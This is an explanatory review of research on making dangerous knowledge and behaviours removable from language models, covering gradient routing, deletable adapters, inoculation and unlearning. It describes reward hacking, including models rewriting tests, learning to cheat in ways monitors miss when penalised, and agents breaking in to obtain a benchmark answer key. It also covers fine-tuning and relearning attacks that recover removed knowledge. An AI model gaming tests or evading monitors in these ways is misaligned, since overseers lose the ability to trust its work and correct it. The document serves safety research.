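The main test used 800-million-parameter models. The ordinary text was 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The four dual-use subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a relatively rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The researchers included general scientific papers in the ordinary text so that a model without virology would still learn the format of scientific papers, and the test would measure knowledge of the subject more than familiarity with the format.

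Each module had 49 million parameters. GRAM scored about 0.98 on virology with the virology module on, nearly level with the baseline. With the modules off, it did about as badly on the removed subjects as models that had never trained on them, and it stayed close to the baseline on ordinary text.

For the attack, the researchers trained on their 512 passages from each removed subject up to 200 times and kept the version with the lowest loss. GRAM resisted the attack about as well as filtering did, while the MaxEnt model again recovered most of the capability it had seemed to lose. This is good evidence that GRAM removes more than post-hoc unlearning does, but the attack was small. EleutherAI used about 600 times as much text against its filtered models, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of the capability from any of these models, including the filtered ones.

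### Seven sizes

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of ordinary text per parameter and 1% as much dual-use text. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. Larger models had lower compute ratios on a removed subject and recovered less under attack.

Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model's progress on virology text mostly comes from learning English, which it could pick up just as well from ordinary text. A larger model already knows English, so more of its progress comes from learning virology, and removing the data or the module removes that part. This is encouraging for both filtering and GRAM. But they note that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms, which is what matters to a developer worried about a pathogen.

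The test's design also partly explains the growing resistance to attack. The attacker always had 512 passages per subject, while the baseline's dual-use training text grew about a hundredfold from the smallest model to the largest, so the attacker would be expected to recover a smaller share.

The 5-billion-parameter model is also a weak basis for predicting results in a model hundreds of times larger, because the researchers trained it only once and used a different procedure from the smaller models. In the smaller models, each update drew on a single type of text, which weakened what the modules learned, so the researchers compensated by showing the models dual-use text three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters they mixed the types within each update, which fixed the weakness, but they kept the extra repetition. They traced GRAM's unexpectedly good virology result with the module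 on to this change. In a separate test at 200 million parameters, mixing the types raised the ratio for kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 but barely changed it for removed subjects, from 0.70 to 0.69, so the virology result is probably not a sign of leakage.

### A filtered base with an adapter

The comparison with LoRA may be the most important in these experiments. Roland and colleagues trained an adapter for each subject on top of a frozen base model trained on filtered data, using a mixture of ordinary text and that subject's papers. The adapters had as many parameters as GRAM's modules, and total training compute was the same. At 800 million parameters, the LoRA approach did about as well as GRAM on ordinary text, kept subjects and removed subjects, and under attack. It also did about as well as GRAM and filtering across the seven model sizes.

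The shape of the removable part doesn't seem to matter. In a test with 100-million-parameter models, GRAM gave nearly the same results when it was built with LoRA adapters instead of its extra neurons. Extra neurons trained on top of a frozen, filtered base performed much like the ordinary adapters, so the differences in results came from the training method.

With the adapter detached, the model is a filtered model, the same thing a supporter of erasure would release. Its weights were not trained on the labelled virology papers, whereas GRAM's general weights were trained on about half of the virology batches. Someone who worries that knowledge will leak from a module into the rest of the network can therefore choose the adapter. The two sides would then disagree only about whether the developer should train an adapter at all and keep the file.

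The adapter also lets the developer decide later which subjects to support. GRAM's modules have to be in place before pretraining begins, so the developer must predict which subjects will need one. With an adapter, a company can release a base model trained on filtered data, then train a virology adapter only if a laboratory asks for one and the company decides the need is worth the risk.

Adapters might not do so well in a frontier model. Roland and colleagues concede that LoRA suits a small amount of dual-use text seen once, and that it may lack the capacity to learn a subject from pretraining-sized data. A company's collection of hacking material could be far larger than 40 million tokens. The researchers also tried fine-tuning a full copy of the base model for each subject. This avoids the capacity limit and performed similarly, but the developer has to store and serve a separate full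 model for every subject.

On the children's stories, the adapters removed more of the unwanted capability than GRAM did (0.69 against 0.77). But their base model was also worse at ordinary stories, so some of the apparent removal probably came from the model being weaker in general.

### Where GRAM does better

Roland and colleagues found that GRAM beat the adapters in two situations, one of which was using several subjects at once. With all four modules on, GRAM was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with more than one of the chosen modules on at a time. Adding the four adapters together made the model worse at every subject.

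A developer can use all sixteen configurations only if the modules combine freely. The reported tests cover six of these configurations: every module off, each one on by itself, and all four on. A developer with only a few kinds of customer also gains less from having all sixteen, because it could train one adapter for each combination it needs.

GRAM also had an advantage when some labels were missing, a condition closer to real training data. The researchers removed half of the labels at random and trained 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and the adapter method treated unlabelled papers as ordinary text, while GRAM kept every module on for them and let the whole network learn. When the modules were then turned off, GRAM's compute ratio on the dual-use subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the other two methods. However, its ratio on ordinary text was also slightly lower, at 0.96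 compared with 0.99.

Nardo had predicted this kind of advantage, reasoning that a model has little need to store a dangerous fact elsewhere if a module already supplies it. Nardo adds that the module has to be big enough to hold the knowledge.

Modules can also be too large. To get good results with half the labels missing, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from 10% of the width of the baseline's MLP to 1.25%. Modules that are on for half the training text can probably learn ordinary knowledge too, which the model loses when someone switches them off.

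The best argument for GRAM over a filtered base is that no company can label trillions of tokens without missing some. But the experiment removed labels at random. A real classifier will tend to miss the same kind of document, such as a virology protocol written as a forum post, and the module may then have been trained on nothing like it. Roland and colleagues list this among their open questions and say that both advantages over LoRA rest on isolated experiments.

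### Removable parts for millions of sources

A separate module for each subject works for four subjects or twenty, but not for a developer that may have to remove any one of millions of documents, because the model would need millions of modules. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) solves this by letting the removable parts overlap.

The models, called NULLs, have two kinds of neurons in each MLP. Shared neurons are on for every document, while each source has its own small selection from a large pool of neurons called sinks. The main experiment used 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, with 100 sinks for each Wikipedia article. A random number generator seeded with the article's title picked these sinks, so the system could reproduce the selection when needed. On average, two articles have only one or two sinks in common.

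Unlike GRAM, NULLs let all the active neurons learn. Ghosal and colleagues argue that the separation happens by itself. Suppose a fact appears in a single article. The shared neurons learn a little of it, but training on millions of other articles keeps disturbing them. The article's sinks are active for only a small fraction of the other articles, so they learn the fact first. The model then predicts the fact well, which leaves the shared neurons little to learn. Facts that appear in many articles keep reaching the shared neurons and stay there.

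They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles and tested it with fill-in-the-blank questions. To remove an article, they switched off its sinks and used those of the most similar article instead. The model then mostly lost the facts found only in the removed article and kept the facts that other articles shared. It closely matched a model retrained without the article. Two removal methods applied after training damaged related facts from other articles about as fast as they removed the target.

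In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, and gave the books their own sinks. With those sinks turned off, the model predicted the books no better than a model not trained on them. When prompted with the first words of the series, it continued with text about a city council.

They then fine-tuned each model on part of the books and measured how well it predicted the rest. A model treated with NPO, a post-hoc method that lowers the probability of the unwanted text, recovered within 10 steps. The NULL with its sinks off relearned the books at the same pace as the model that had never been trained on them. On four general benchmarks it averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for a standard model of the same size.

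These are strong results for removing a book or an article, but virology is harder to remove. If each paper is its own source, a laboratory method that appears in a thousand papers counts as a shared fact, so NULLs would keep it in the shared neurons by design. To remove the subject, the developer would have to treat all the virology papers as one source before training, as GRAM does. Ghosal and colleagues say that requests that don't match a predefined source remain an open problem.

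Permanent deletion also affects other material more than it would with a GRAM module. Each sink serves about 75,000 of the six million articles, so erasing one article's sinks takes a little away from many others. This could matter to a developer that has to permanently delete thousands of documents, though not to one that only switches sinks on and off.

### Objections and missing tests

Jack Sanderson, replying to Nardo's essay, objected that the leading companies will choose whichever method reduces performance the least. In the 2024 experiments, more routing meant worse results on the data the model was supposed to keep, and Sanderson expected filtering to do better whenever the labels were complete. He thought gradient routing was valuable when good labels are too hard to get.

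GRAM weakens this objection but does not remove it. In the test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on ordinary text and filtering scored 0.96, a difference within the margin of error. But in the test with up to 20 topics, GRAM stayed at about 0.88. For a company that spends a billion dollars on training, a ratio of 0.88 would be like wasting $120 million. That may be cheaper than a second training run, but it is a large expense for a company that wants only one version.

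The tests measured only prediction, so they don't show whether an approved laboratory would get useful answers with the virology module on, or whether an attacker would get dangerous ones with it off. A model could lose the vocabulary of virology and still give sound advice about growing cells.

Nobody has yet shown that the separation survives the training that follows pretraining, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and apply reinforcement learning. Both steps change the model's weights. If developers do this training with the virology module on, the general weights may learn some virology or come to depend on the module. If they do it with the module off, the version that the laboratory uses, with the module on, may behave in ways that nobody trained or tested. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training would strengthen or weaken the separation, and Ghosal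 and colleagues haven't tested this for NULLs either. This is probably the most serious gap in the case for a module, because any product a vetted laboratory would use has gone through such training.

Some objections to keeping a module apply equally to erasure. One reader asked Roland and colleagues whether GRAM would still be useful once models could work out missing knowledge or learn it from their prompts. Filtering has the same problem, so this objection gives a developer no reason to prefer one method over the other.

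Running GRAM in a company's training system would also take considerable engineering work. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used it in any production model and says it is not sure it ever will.

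## The case for a module that is thrown away before release

A vaccine laboratory has a good reason to want a virology module, but no customer has a comparable reason to want a coding model that cheats on its tests. If a developer manages to collect the cheating in a removable part, it can therefore delete that part and keep no copy. Ward and colleagues take this approach, letting the removable part learn the cheating so that training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn it.

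Cheating on rewards can do real damage. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) mentions it as a suggested explanation for a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents running an internal OpenAI model broke in to get the answer key to a cybersecurity benchmark.

### How a penalty can backfire

GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, has the model write a group of attempts at the same task. It then compares each attempt's reward with those of the group by calculating an advantage:

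advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In one of Ward and colleagues' small experiments, a model answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earns a reward of 1.0. The researchers built in a flaw by adding 0.1 for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" on questions about colour. The model is supposed to answer "A banana is yellow", but "A banana is actually yellow" earns 1.1. A monitor, here a simple word check, catches "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but misses "indeed".

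If the developer subtracts 10 points whenever the monitor flags an answer, "A banana is actually yellow" now earns −8.9, and the model soon stops saying it. Suppose the next group has 32 answers, half of them "A banana is yellow" and half "A banana is indeed yellow". The mean reward is 1.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.05, so the plain answers get an advantage of about −1 and the others about +1. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a difference of 0.1 in reward into a difference of about 2 in advantage, which pushes the model strongly towards "indeed". In the experiment, the penalised model ended up saying "indeed" consistently, and the monitor no longer flagged its answers.

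Realistic monitors have the same weakness. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. They penalised whatever a monitor flagged. The monitor was either a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) or another language model acting as a judge. In most runs the model still ended up cheating, because it learned to do so in ways the monitor missed.

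They then simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time worked at least as well as real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. A model can learn to exploit a real monitor's mistakes because they follow a pattern, which random mistakes don't. Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed more cheating but also increased the model's incentive to evade the monitor. Under weak penalties, the model cheated despite the lower reward.

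Penalties can still work well if the developer can detect every kind of cheating. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around an arithmetic game. The model might get the numbers 44, 19 and 35 and have to reach 98 using each once. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. It can cheat by rewriting the test so it always passes, or by changing the numbers or the target to make the problem easier. Every cheat involves tampering with a file, so a program can catch them all by comparing the files before and after. With that detector, penalties reduced cheating from over 90% to below 20%, and the model kept getting better at solving the puzzles honestly.

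Filtering worked even better there. The model had learned to cheat from earlier fine-tuning data in which 1.2% of the examples showed cheating. When Khalifa and colleagues removed those examples first, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. But two of the eight models they tested learned to cheat without any such examples, so filtering would not always be enough.

Wong and colleagues also got much better results from improved monitors. In a medical chat environment, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. A more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier training problems together reduced this cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole. A disposable module is therefore most useful against cheating that the developer can only partly detect and can't easily remove from the data.

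### How GRAFT works

GRAFT is short for gradient routing adapter fine-tuning. Ward and colleagues freeze a pretrained model and add two equally large groups of neurons to the MLP in every layer. One group is the RETAIN adapter, meant for wanted behaviour, and the other is the FORGET adapter, meant for cheating. In an 8-billion-parameter model, each has about 28 million parameters. Each training step then goes as follows:

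1. With both adapters on, the model writes a group of attempts at each task. The ordinary reward scores them, flaws included.
2. The monitor flags the attempts that it recognises as cheating, but their rewards stay the same.
3. Unflagged attempts update both adapters. Flagged attempts update only FORGET, at double strength.
4. With FORGET off, the model also attempts some tasks from a separate anchor environment, ideally one where cheating is impossible. These attempts update only RETAIN.

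After the last step, the developer deletes FORGET and releases the base model with RETAIN attached. If G stands for the summed gradients from each kind of attempt, the updates are

RETAIN: G(unflagged) + 0 × G(flagged) + G(anchor)

FORGET: G(unflagged) + 2 × G(flagged)

The doubling matters because flagged attempts train only one adapter instead of two. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged cheating only about half as strongly as unflagged cheating. The monitor would then act as a weak penalty, and training would again favor cheating that evades it.

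Ward and colleagues also changed how GRPO calculates the group mean. Suppose half the answers in a group are "A banana is yellow", earning 1.0, and half are "A banana is actually yellow", earning 1.1. With the usual mean of 1.05, the plain answers would get an advantage of about −1. Since RETAIN learns only from the plain answers, training would push it away from the behaviour the developer wants. GRAFT leaves flagged answers out of the mean, which becomes 1.0, so the plain answers get an advantage of zero.

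The anchor tasks prepare RETAIN to work alone. In the main training environment both adapters are always on, so RETAIN could come to depend on FORGET and fail once the developer deletes it. Roland and colleagues had a similar problem with GRAM and also trained the general weights with the modules off part of the time.

Under GRAFT, "A banana is actually yellow" still earns 1.1, but only FORGET learns from it. Replacing "actually" with "indeed" would earn the same reward. Using both words would earn 1.2, but the monitor would detect "actually", so only FORGET would learn from that answer too. An answer that contains "indeed" without "actually" still updates both adapters. GRAFT does not prevent this, so it works only if such answers are rare or teach RETAIN little.

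The type of adapter seems to matter, although it made little difference in Roland and colleagues' experiments. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated the two kinds of behaviour less well than added neurons did. Two LoRAs on the same weight matrix add up to a single change in that matrix, so an unflagged attempt tends to push both in the same direction and make them alike. Groups of added neurons have their own input and output weights, so they can more easily learn different things.

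### The arithmetic game with a weak monitor

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Countdown-Code with Qwen3-8B. They first fine-tuned the model on Khalifa and colleagues' examples, which left it cheating on 4.7% of attempts. They then gave it a monitor that caught only one kind of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes. The monitor missed attempts that deleted the rule about using each number once, or that swapped in easier numbers. These are the cheating rates after reinforcement learning, counting every kind of cheating:

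| Method | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty on flagged attempts | about 26% |
| GRAFT without routing | about 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |
| GRAFT without anchor tasks | 0.4% |

The penalised model learned to delete the rule about using each number once, which the monitor couldn't detect. It never replaced the test with one that always passes. A developer choosing among the alternatives to GRAFT using only observable scores would have picked a penalised model that cheated 28% of the time.

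With both adapters on, the GRAFT model replaced the test on up to 38% of attempts, so it did learn to cheat. Deleting FORGET removed almost all of the cheating. In the version without routing, every attempt updated both adapters, and deleting one still left a lot of cheating. This suggests that GRAFT works because of where it sends the flagged attempts, and that deleting half the new neurons isn't enough by itself.

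GRAFT also preserved most of what the model was meant to learn. On a version of the game where cheating is impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning, roughly matching the best alternatives. The researchers ran GRAFT with eight random seeds, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run.

But Khalifa and colleagues had already shown that comparing the files catches every cheat in this game. Ward and colleagues deliberately used a weaker monitor and say they chose environments where penalties lead to undetected cheating. Their results show that GRAFT can help when that happens, but they didn't measure how often it happens in real training.

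### Six small environments

The banana questions come from one of six environments in which Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model. In the other five, the model had to repeat a phrase, add numbers, sort a list, name a city's country or answer questions in different styles. Each environment had a flaw in its reward and a monitor that caught only some ways of exploiting it. In the sorting task, for example, the model could earn reward by copying the list in its original order, and the monitor missed copies with commas added between the numbers.

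Penalising flagged attempts or dropping them from training left the model cheating almost entirely in ways the monitor missed. GRAFT reduced both detectable and undetectable cheating to almost nothing, and the model still improved at the intended tasks. The anchor tasks mattered more here than in the arithmetic game. Without them, performance on the intended task fell to almost zero in two environments and below the untrained model's level in a third.

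In these six environments, though, the monitor did affect the reward somewhat. Ward and colleagues struggled to design separate anchor tasks for such a weak model, so they used the same tasks with FORGET off and penalised attempts that the monitor flagged. These anchor attempts made up a fifth of the attempts in each step. In another test, they replaced them with questions on which the model could not cheat. Cheating after deletion was still zero, but the anchor questions alone may explain why the model improved at its tasks.

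In another test, the monitor was made to flag only a half, a quarter or a tenth of the cheating it could detect. GRAFT left less cheating than the penalty did at every detection rate, but its model was often worse at the intended task.

The kind of cheating that a monitor misses may matter more than how much it misses. In the addition task, the monitor caught "indeed" and missed the other three words. When the monitor instead missed "indeed" and caught the other three, the GRAFT model still cheated about 60% of the time after the researchers deleted FORGET. Before training, most of the cheating answers had contained "indeed", so this second monitor had much less to send to FORGET. A developer would need a monitor that catches the common forms of cheating, but can't easily check this for forms the developer doesn't know about.

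### Coding agents

The largest test used Qwen3-32B and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a fixed set of examples rather than from its own attempts. The examples were records of stronger models working on programming tasks over many steps, and half of these records showed cheating. Ward and colleagues labelled a fifth of the cheating records and trained only FORGET on those. They mixed the remaining cheating records with the honest ones and trained both adapters on them, apart from 1% that served as anchor examples.

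They then tested the model on 99 new tasks that had exploitable flaws, with and without a prompt telling it to look for a way to cheat. With that prompt, the GRAFT model never cheated. The untrained model and a model trained only on the honest records each cheated on about 30% of tasks. When the researchers trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the model cheated on about 80%. The GRAFT model solved about as many tasks honestly as the model trained only on honest records.

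GRAFT therefore did better than perfect filtering on this measure. Filtering avoids teaching the model to cheat, but it doesn't change how the model responds when told to cheat. A developer may not want that change. Ward and colleagues point out that a model that ignores an instruction to cheat is failing to follow instructions, and a company that wants to find flaws in its own tests might need a model that will look for them.

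Without the prompt, models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the model trained without routing solved more tasks than the GRAFT model. These differences are hard to interpret because the researchers trained only one model per method. Even the result of zero out of 99 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The researchers also chose the labelled records at random, whereas a real monitor would tend to miss particular kinds of cheating, so this test was easier in that respect than the arithmetic game.

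### Adapters that learn the bad trait first

GRAFT trains both adapters at the same time, whereas an older approach trains the bad one first. In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) wanted to protect companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, since a few harmful examples can undo the model's refusals. They trained a small LoRA, which they called a security vector, on 100 harmful questions and answers. They kept it switched on but frozen while fine-tuning the model on the customer's data, then switched it off.

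This works because a model learns little from an example it already predicts well. Training pushes up the score of each token in the training text in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the model alone gives a harmful word a probability of 0.1, this factor is 0.9. If the security vector raises the probability to 0.9, the factor falls to 0.1, so the model's own weights change much less. The vector has little effect on harmless text, so the model can learn from that text as usual.

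Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 harmful examples. Without the vector, 55% of its answers to harmful requests got the highest harmfulness score, and with the vector none did. With the vector, the model could still learn a new task mixed in with the harmful examples. Its score on school mathematics fell from 22.2% to 20.5% with the vector and to 19.6% without it, so the harmful data or the extra training probably caused the drop. Protection weakened when the fine-tuning used steps five times as large as those used to train the vector, but training a new vector with the larger steps restored the protection.

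Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, developed this into a more general method for data that teaches a good trait and a bad one together:

1. Train a LoRA on examples that show only the bad trait. This is the inoculation adapter.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second LoRA on the mixed data.
3. Detach the inoculation adapter and release the model with only the second LoRA.

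In one experiment, the mixed data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in many other situations. They trained the inoculation adapter on ordinary chat questions with malicious answers, which included neither French nor extreme sports. The adapter still suppressed the broader misbehaviour better than the older methods did, and the model learned to answer in French. In six of the experiments, adapters trained on unrelated questions suppressed the bad trait about as well as those trained on questions from the mixed data, so a developer could reuse one adapter for many tasks.

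Across nine experiments with five families of models, inoculation adapters strongly suppressed bad traits. They also suppressed part of what the model was supposed to learn, and did so more than two simpler methods, inoculation prompting and preventative steering. Riché and colleagues therefore added gates, small trainable parts that weaken the adapter on some tokens. The gated versions kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the bad ones less. The confidence intervals were wide and results varied a lot between experiments, so it is unclear how much better any version is than the simpler methods.

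The researchers also tested whether any frozen adapter would work. One with random weights had almost no effect. One trained on an unrelated trait reduced the bad trait somewhat, but much less than the right adapter did. So what the adapter has learned matters, though part of the effect may come from training with something attached and then removing it.

One of the nine experiments involved a capability instead of a tendency. The training data contained French answers written in a cipher, and the researchers wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. With an inoculation adapter already trained on the cipher, the model learned to answer in French and didn't reliably learn to use the cipher, even though the training data contained no unencoded French. This hints that a disposable adapter could keep knowledge as well as behaviour out of a model. But a cipher is a single skill with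 clear rules, and nobody has shown that the method works for a subject as broad as virology.

### Changing the prompt or the activations instead

Inoculation prompting gets a similar effect without an adapter. The developer adds a request for the bad behaviour to each training prompt, then leaves it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that should find a number's smallest prime divisor. The test checks only that the answer for 10 is 2, and the training example cheats by always returning 2. The added instruction says that the code should work only on the test provided. Because the cheating answer now follows the prompt, training puts less pressure on the model to cheat when it isn't told to.

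They trained a 7-billion-parameter model entirely on cheating examples like this one. With two of the four instructions they tried, it wrote more correct solutions after training than before. Instructions worked better if they could already make the untrained model misbehave, so developers can test them before training to help choose one. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

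Preventative steering changes the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. The developer finds a direction in that activity that corresponds to the bad trait, adds it at one layer throughout training, and stops adding it afterwards:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the model's internal activity at that layer, v is the direction and α sets the strength. Wichers and colleagues consider this a variant of inoculation prompting.

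Both methods are simpler than training a separate adapter. Riché and colleagues cite a result from a company's production reinforcement learning, in which inoculation prompting reduced the wider misbehaviour caused by reward hacking by 75% to 90%. Inoculation prompting works less well on behaviour that a prompt can't produce, such as using an unfamiliar cipher or writing hate speech that the model refuses to write. The trained model can also still misbehave when a prompt resembles the training instruction, which happened less often with inoculation adapters.

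In the arithmetic game, inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and both taught the models less of the intended task than GRAFT did. When Ward and colleagues changed the game so that cheating was possible on only half the prompts, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both measures. A developer would probably want to try inoculation prompting first, since it only requires adding a sentence to the training data.

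### Why undetected cheating might disappear too

GRAFT trains FORGET alone only on attempts flagged as cheating, yet in most tests deleting FORGET also removed the undetected cheating. How much RETAIN learns from undetected cheating depends on how often it occurs in training and how much each instance changes RETAIN. Ward and colleagues propose three explanations for why deleting FORGET removed this cheating too.

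The first explanation is that the model has less reason to explore. If it can already earn a high reward by replacing the test, it gains little by finding another way to cheat. This fits the arithmetic game, where the kinds of cheating that the monitor missed never became common during training. It can't explain the result with Qwen3-32B, because supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of examples, so the model doesn't explore. It also can't explain the small environments where the model kept cheating in undetectable ways throughout training.

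Another possible explanation is inoculation, as with the security vector. Once FORGET has learned to cheat in ways that the monitor catches, it may also make other kinds of cheating more likely. The model would then predict those attempts well, so they would cause only small changes to RETAIN. GRAFT did better than an inoculation adapter with Qwen3-32B, which suggests that inoculation isn't the whole explanation, though the comparison again relied on one model per method.

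The third explanation is absorption, in which FORGET takes up most of the learning from undetected attempts, but Ward and colleagues call their evidence for this weak.

The explanations matter because they predict different failures. If GRAFT works mainly by reducing exploration, it could fail when an undetected cheat earns more reward than a detected one, since the model could then gain reward by switching. If it works mainly through inoculation or absorption, it could fail when the undetected cheat differs too much from what FORGET has learned. FORGET increased some kinds of cheating in two other coding environments, so it had learned more than one narrow trick, but this doesn't show that it would cover every kind of cheating a monitor might miss.

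### When GRAFT fails

GRAFT can't teach a task that the model never attempts honestly. In one version of the sorting task, the model copied the list on every prompt, even when copying earned no reward. It produced no sorted lists for training to reinforce, so RETAIN didn't learn to sort. A penalty did slightly better in this version because it offset the reward for some of the copying.

Deleting FORGET may also remove part of what the model learned about the task, because honest attempts update both adapters. Ward and colleagues suggest this as one reason GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did.

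Every version of GRAFT in these experiments needed labels for at least part of the cheating. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to avoid labels by starting one adapter in a direction associated with cheating. The method suppressed about 63% of the cheating, less than methods that use labels. A method that needs no labels would be valuable for kinds of cheating that nobody has thought of yet, but this result is too weak for a developer to rely on.

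The reinforcement learning tests are also simpler than the training companies do. The model answered each task in a single turn, and the monitors were fixed rules with simple blind spots. A company would more likely use a language model as its monitor and train agents that work over many steps. Ward and colleagues haven't tested that combination.

A developer can combine GRAFT with penalties. Ward and colleagues suggest using some monitors to set penalties and others to decide which attempts to route to FORGET. A program that reliably detects changed files would suit a penalty, because the model can't easily get around it. A language model that looks for suspicious reasoning would suit routing, because its mistakes are easier to exploit.

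Another drawback of GRAFT is that the model keeps cheating until training ends, because the version that generates the training attempts has FORGET switched on. Penalties are meant to avoid this. The cheating is harmless in an arithmetic game, but an agent with access to real computer systems could do damage during training that deleting the adapter afterwards wouldn't undo. A developer using GRAFT with such agents would need to contain them more carefully during training than the experiments so far have required.

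## Whether training can erase what a model already knows

Filtering and gradient routing both require a developer to decide what to separate before the model learns it. If a developer could erase virology from a finished model, it could train once on everything and decide afterwards. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) suggested this for closed models. The public would get the erased version, and approved users such as virology researchers would get the original. They published an erasure method, RMU, along with the WMDP exam, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer attacks. They reported that adversarial prompts couldn't recover the knowledge RMU removed.

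### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent tends to wreck a model because its loss has no upper limit. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses a loss that levels off:

L_forget = (2/β) ln(1 + r^β)

Here r is the probability the model now gives to a forbidden passage, divided by the probability the original model gave it, and β is a setting. As r approaches zero, the loss flattens and training stops lowering the passage's probability.

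MaxEnt maximises the model's uncertainty on forbidden text. Its fixed target is an equal probability for every token in the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, each gets a probability of 0.00001, so the loss settles at about 11.5. Gradient ascent can push the loss well above that, making the correct token less likely than a random one.

RMU works inside the network:

L_forget = ‖M(x) − c·u‖²

M(x) is the activity of a middle layer on forbidden text x, u is a random direction chosen in advance, and c sets its length. The later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the text is about virology.

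All these methods start from the trained weights and measure success by the model's outputs or by the activity of one layer. Training can meet either measure by preventing the model from using a stored fact in its answer, while leaving the fact in the weights.

A low exam score can also mean that the model has lost far more than its knowledge of virology. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods and tested the models on written answers as well as multiple choice. On one question about synthetic viruses, models trained with the NPO and RMU methods picked the same wrong option. When asked to write an answer, the NPO model repeated "@nate" over and over, and the RMU model wrote a nonsensical sentence.

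### Bringing back facts the attacker doesn't have

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, nobody could tell from the weights whether the right answer had been 1948 or 1949:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the answer, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so the researchers estimated it by attacking the model with the fine-tuning test from Roger's argument for removal.

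They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and divided each set of questions into five groups of 157. They applied unlearning to all five groups, fine-tuned the model on four of them (628 questions), and tested it on the fifth. One set contained questions about the years in which unrelated twentieth-century events took place. The other sets came from WMDP, with overlapping questions removed, and from MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects.

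Fine-tuning can raise a score simply by getting the model used to the exam, so they gave the original model the same training and compared the two:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after the attack ÷ original model's accuracy after the same training

Gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU and training on wrong answers all had recovery rates of at least 88% on facts the model had learned in pretraining. These rates slightly overstate how much knowledge survived, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that about 80% of its accuracy above guessing had survived.

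Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's score on knowledge it was meant to keep fell to 25%, and the attack still recovered most of the forbidden answers. The facts therefore don't seem to have survived because the training was mild enough to spare other subjects.

The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same attack, so these two methods, unlike RMU, had removed nearly all knowledge of the birthdays. Facts from a brief fine-tuning are apparently easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Many researchers test new methods on TOFU, a collection of facts about fictitious authors that they first have to teach the model, so success on TOFU is weak evidence that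 a method can remove virology knowledge learned in pretraining.

The test can show that information is present but can't prove that it is gone, because a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might still pass. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by training a model to hide some people's birthdays and reveal other people's. The attack raised the model's accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the test is fairly hard to evade. The test also requires facts that are independent of each other. A skill such as coding is hard to divide into unrelated halves, so the test provides little evidence of whether a developer has erased one.

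### What later attacks found

Fan and colleagues separated two kinds of fine-tuning. In one, an attacker trains the unlearned model on the forbidden texts for 100 steps of four passages each. In the other, somebody trains it on an unrelated task, such as school mathematics problems, and may not intend an attack at all. These are results for Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model:

| Method | WMDP score after unlearning | After relearning | After training on school mathematics | Mathematics score after unlearning |
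|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 36% | 69% | 60% | 0% |
| RMU | 32% | 79% | 32% | 90% |

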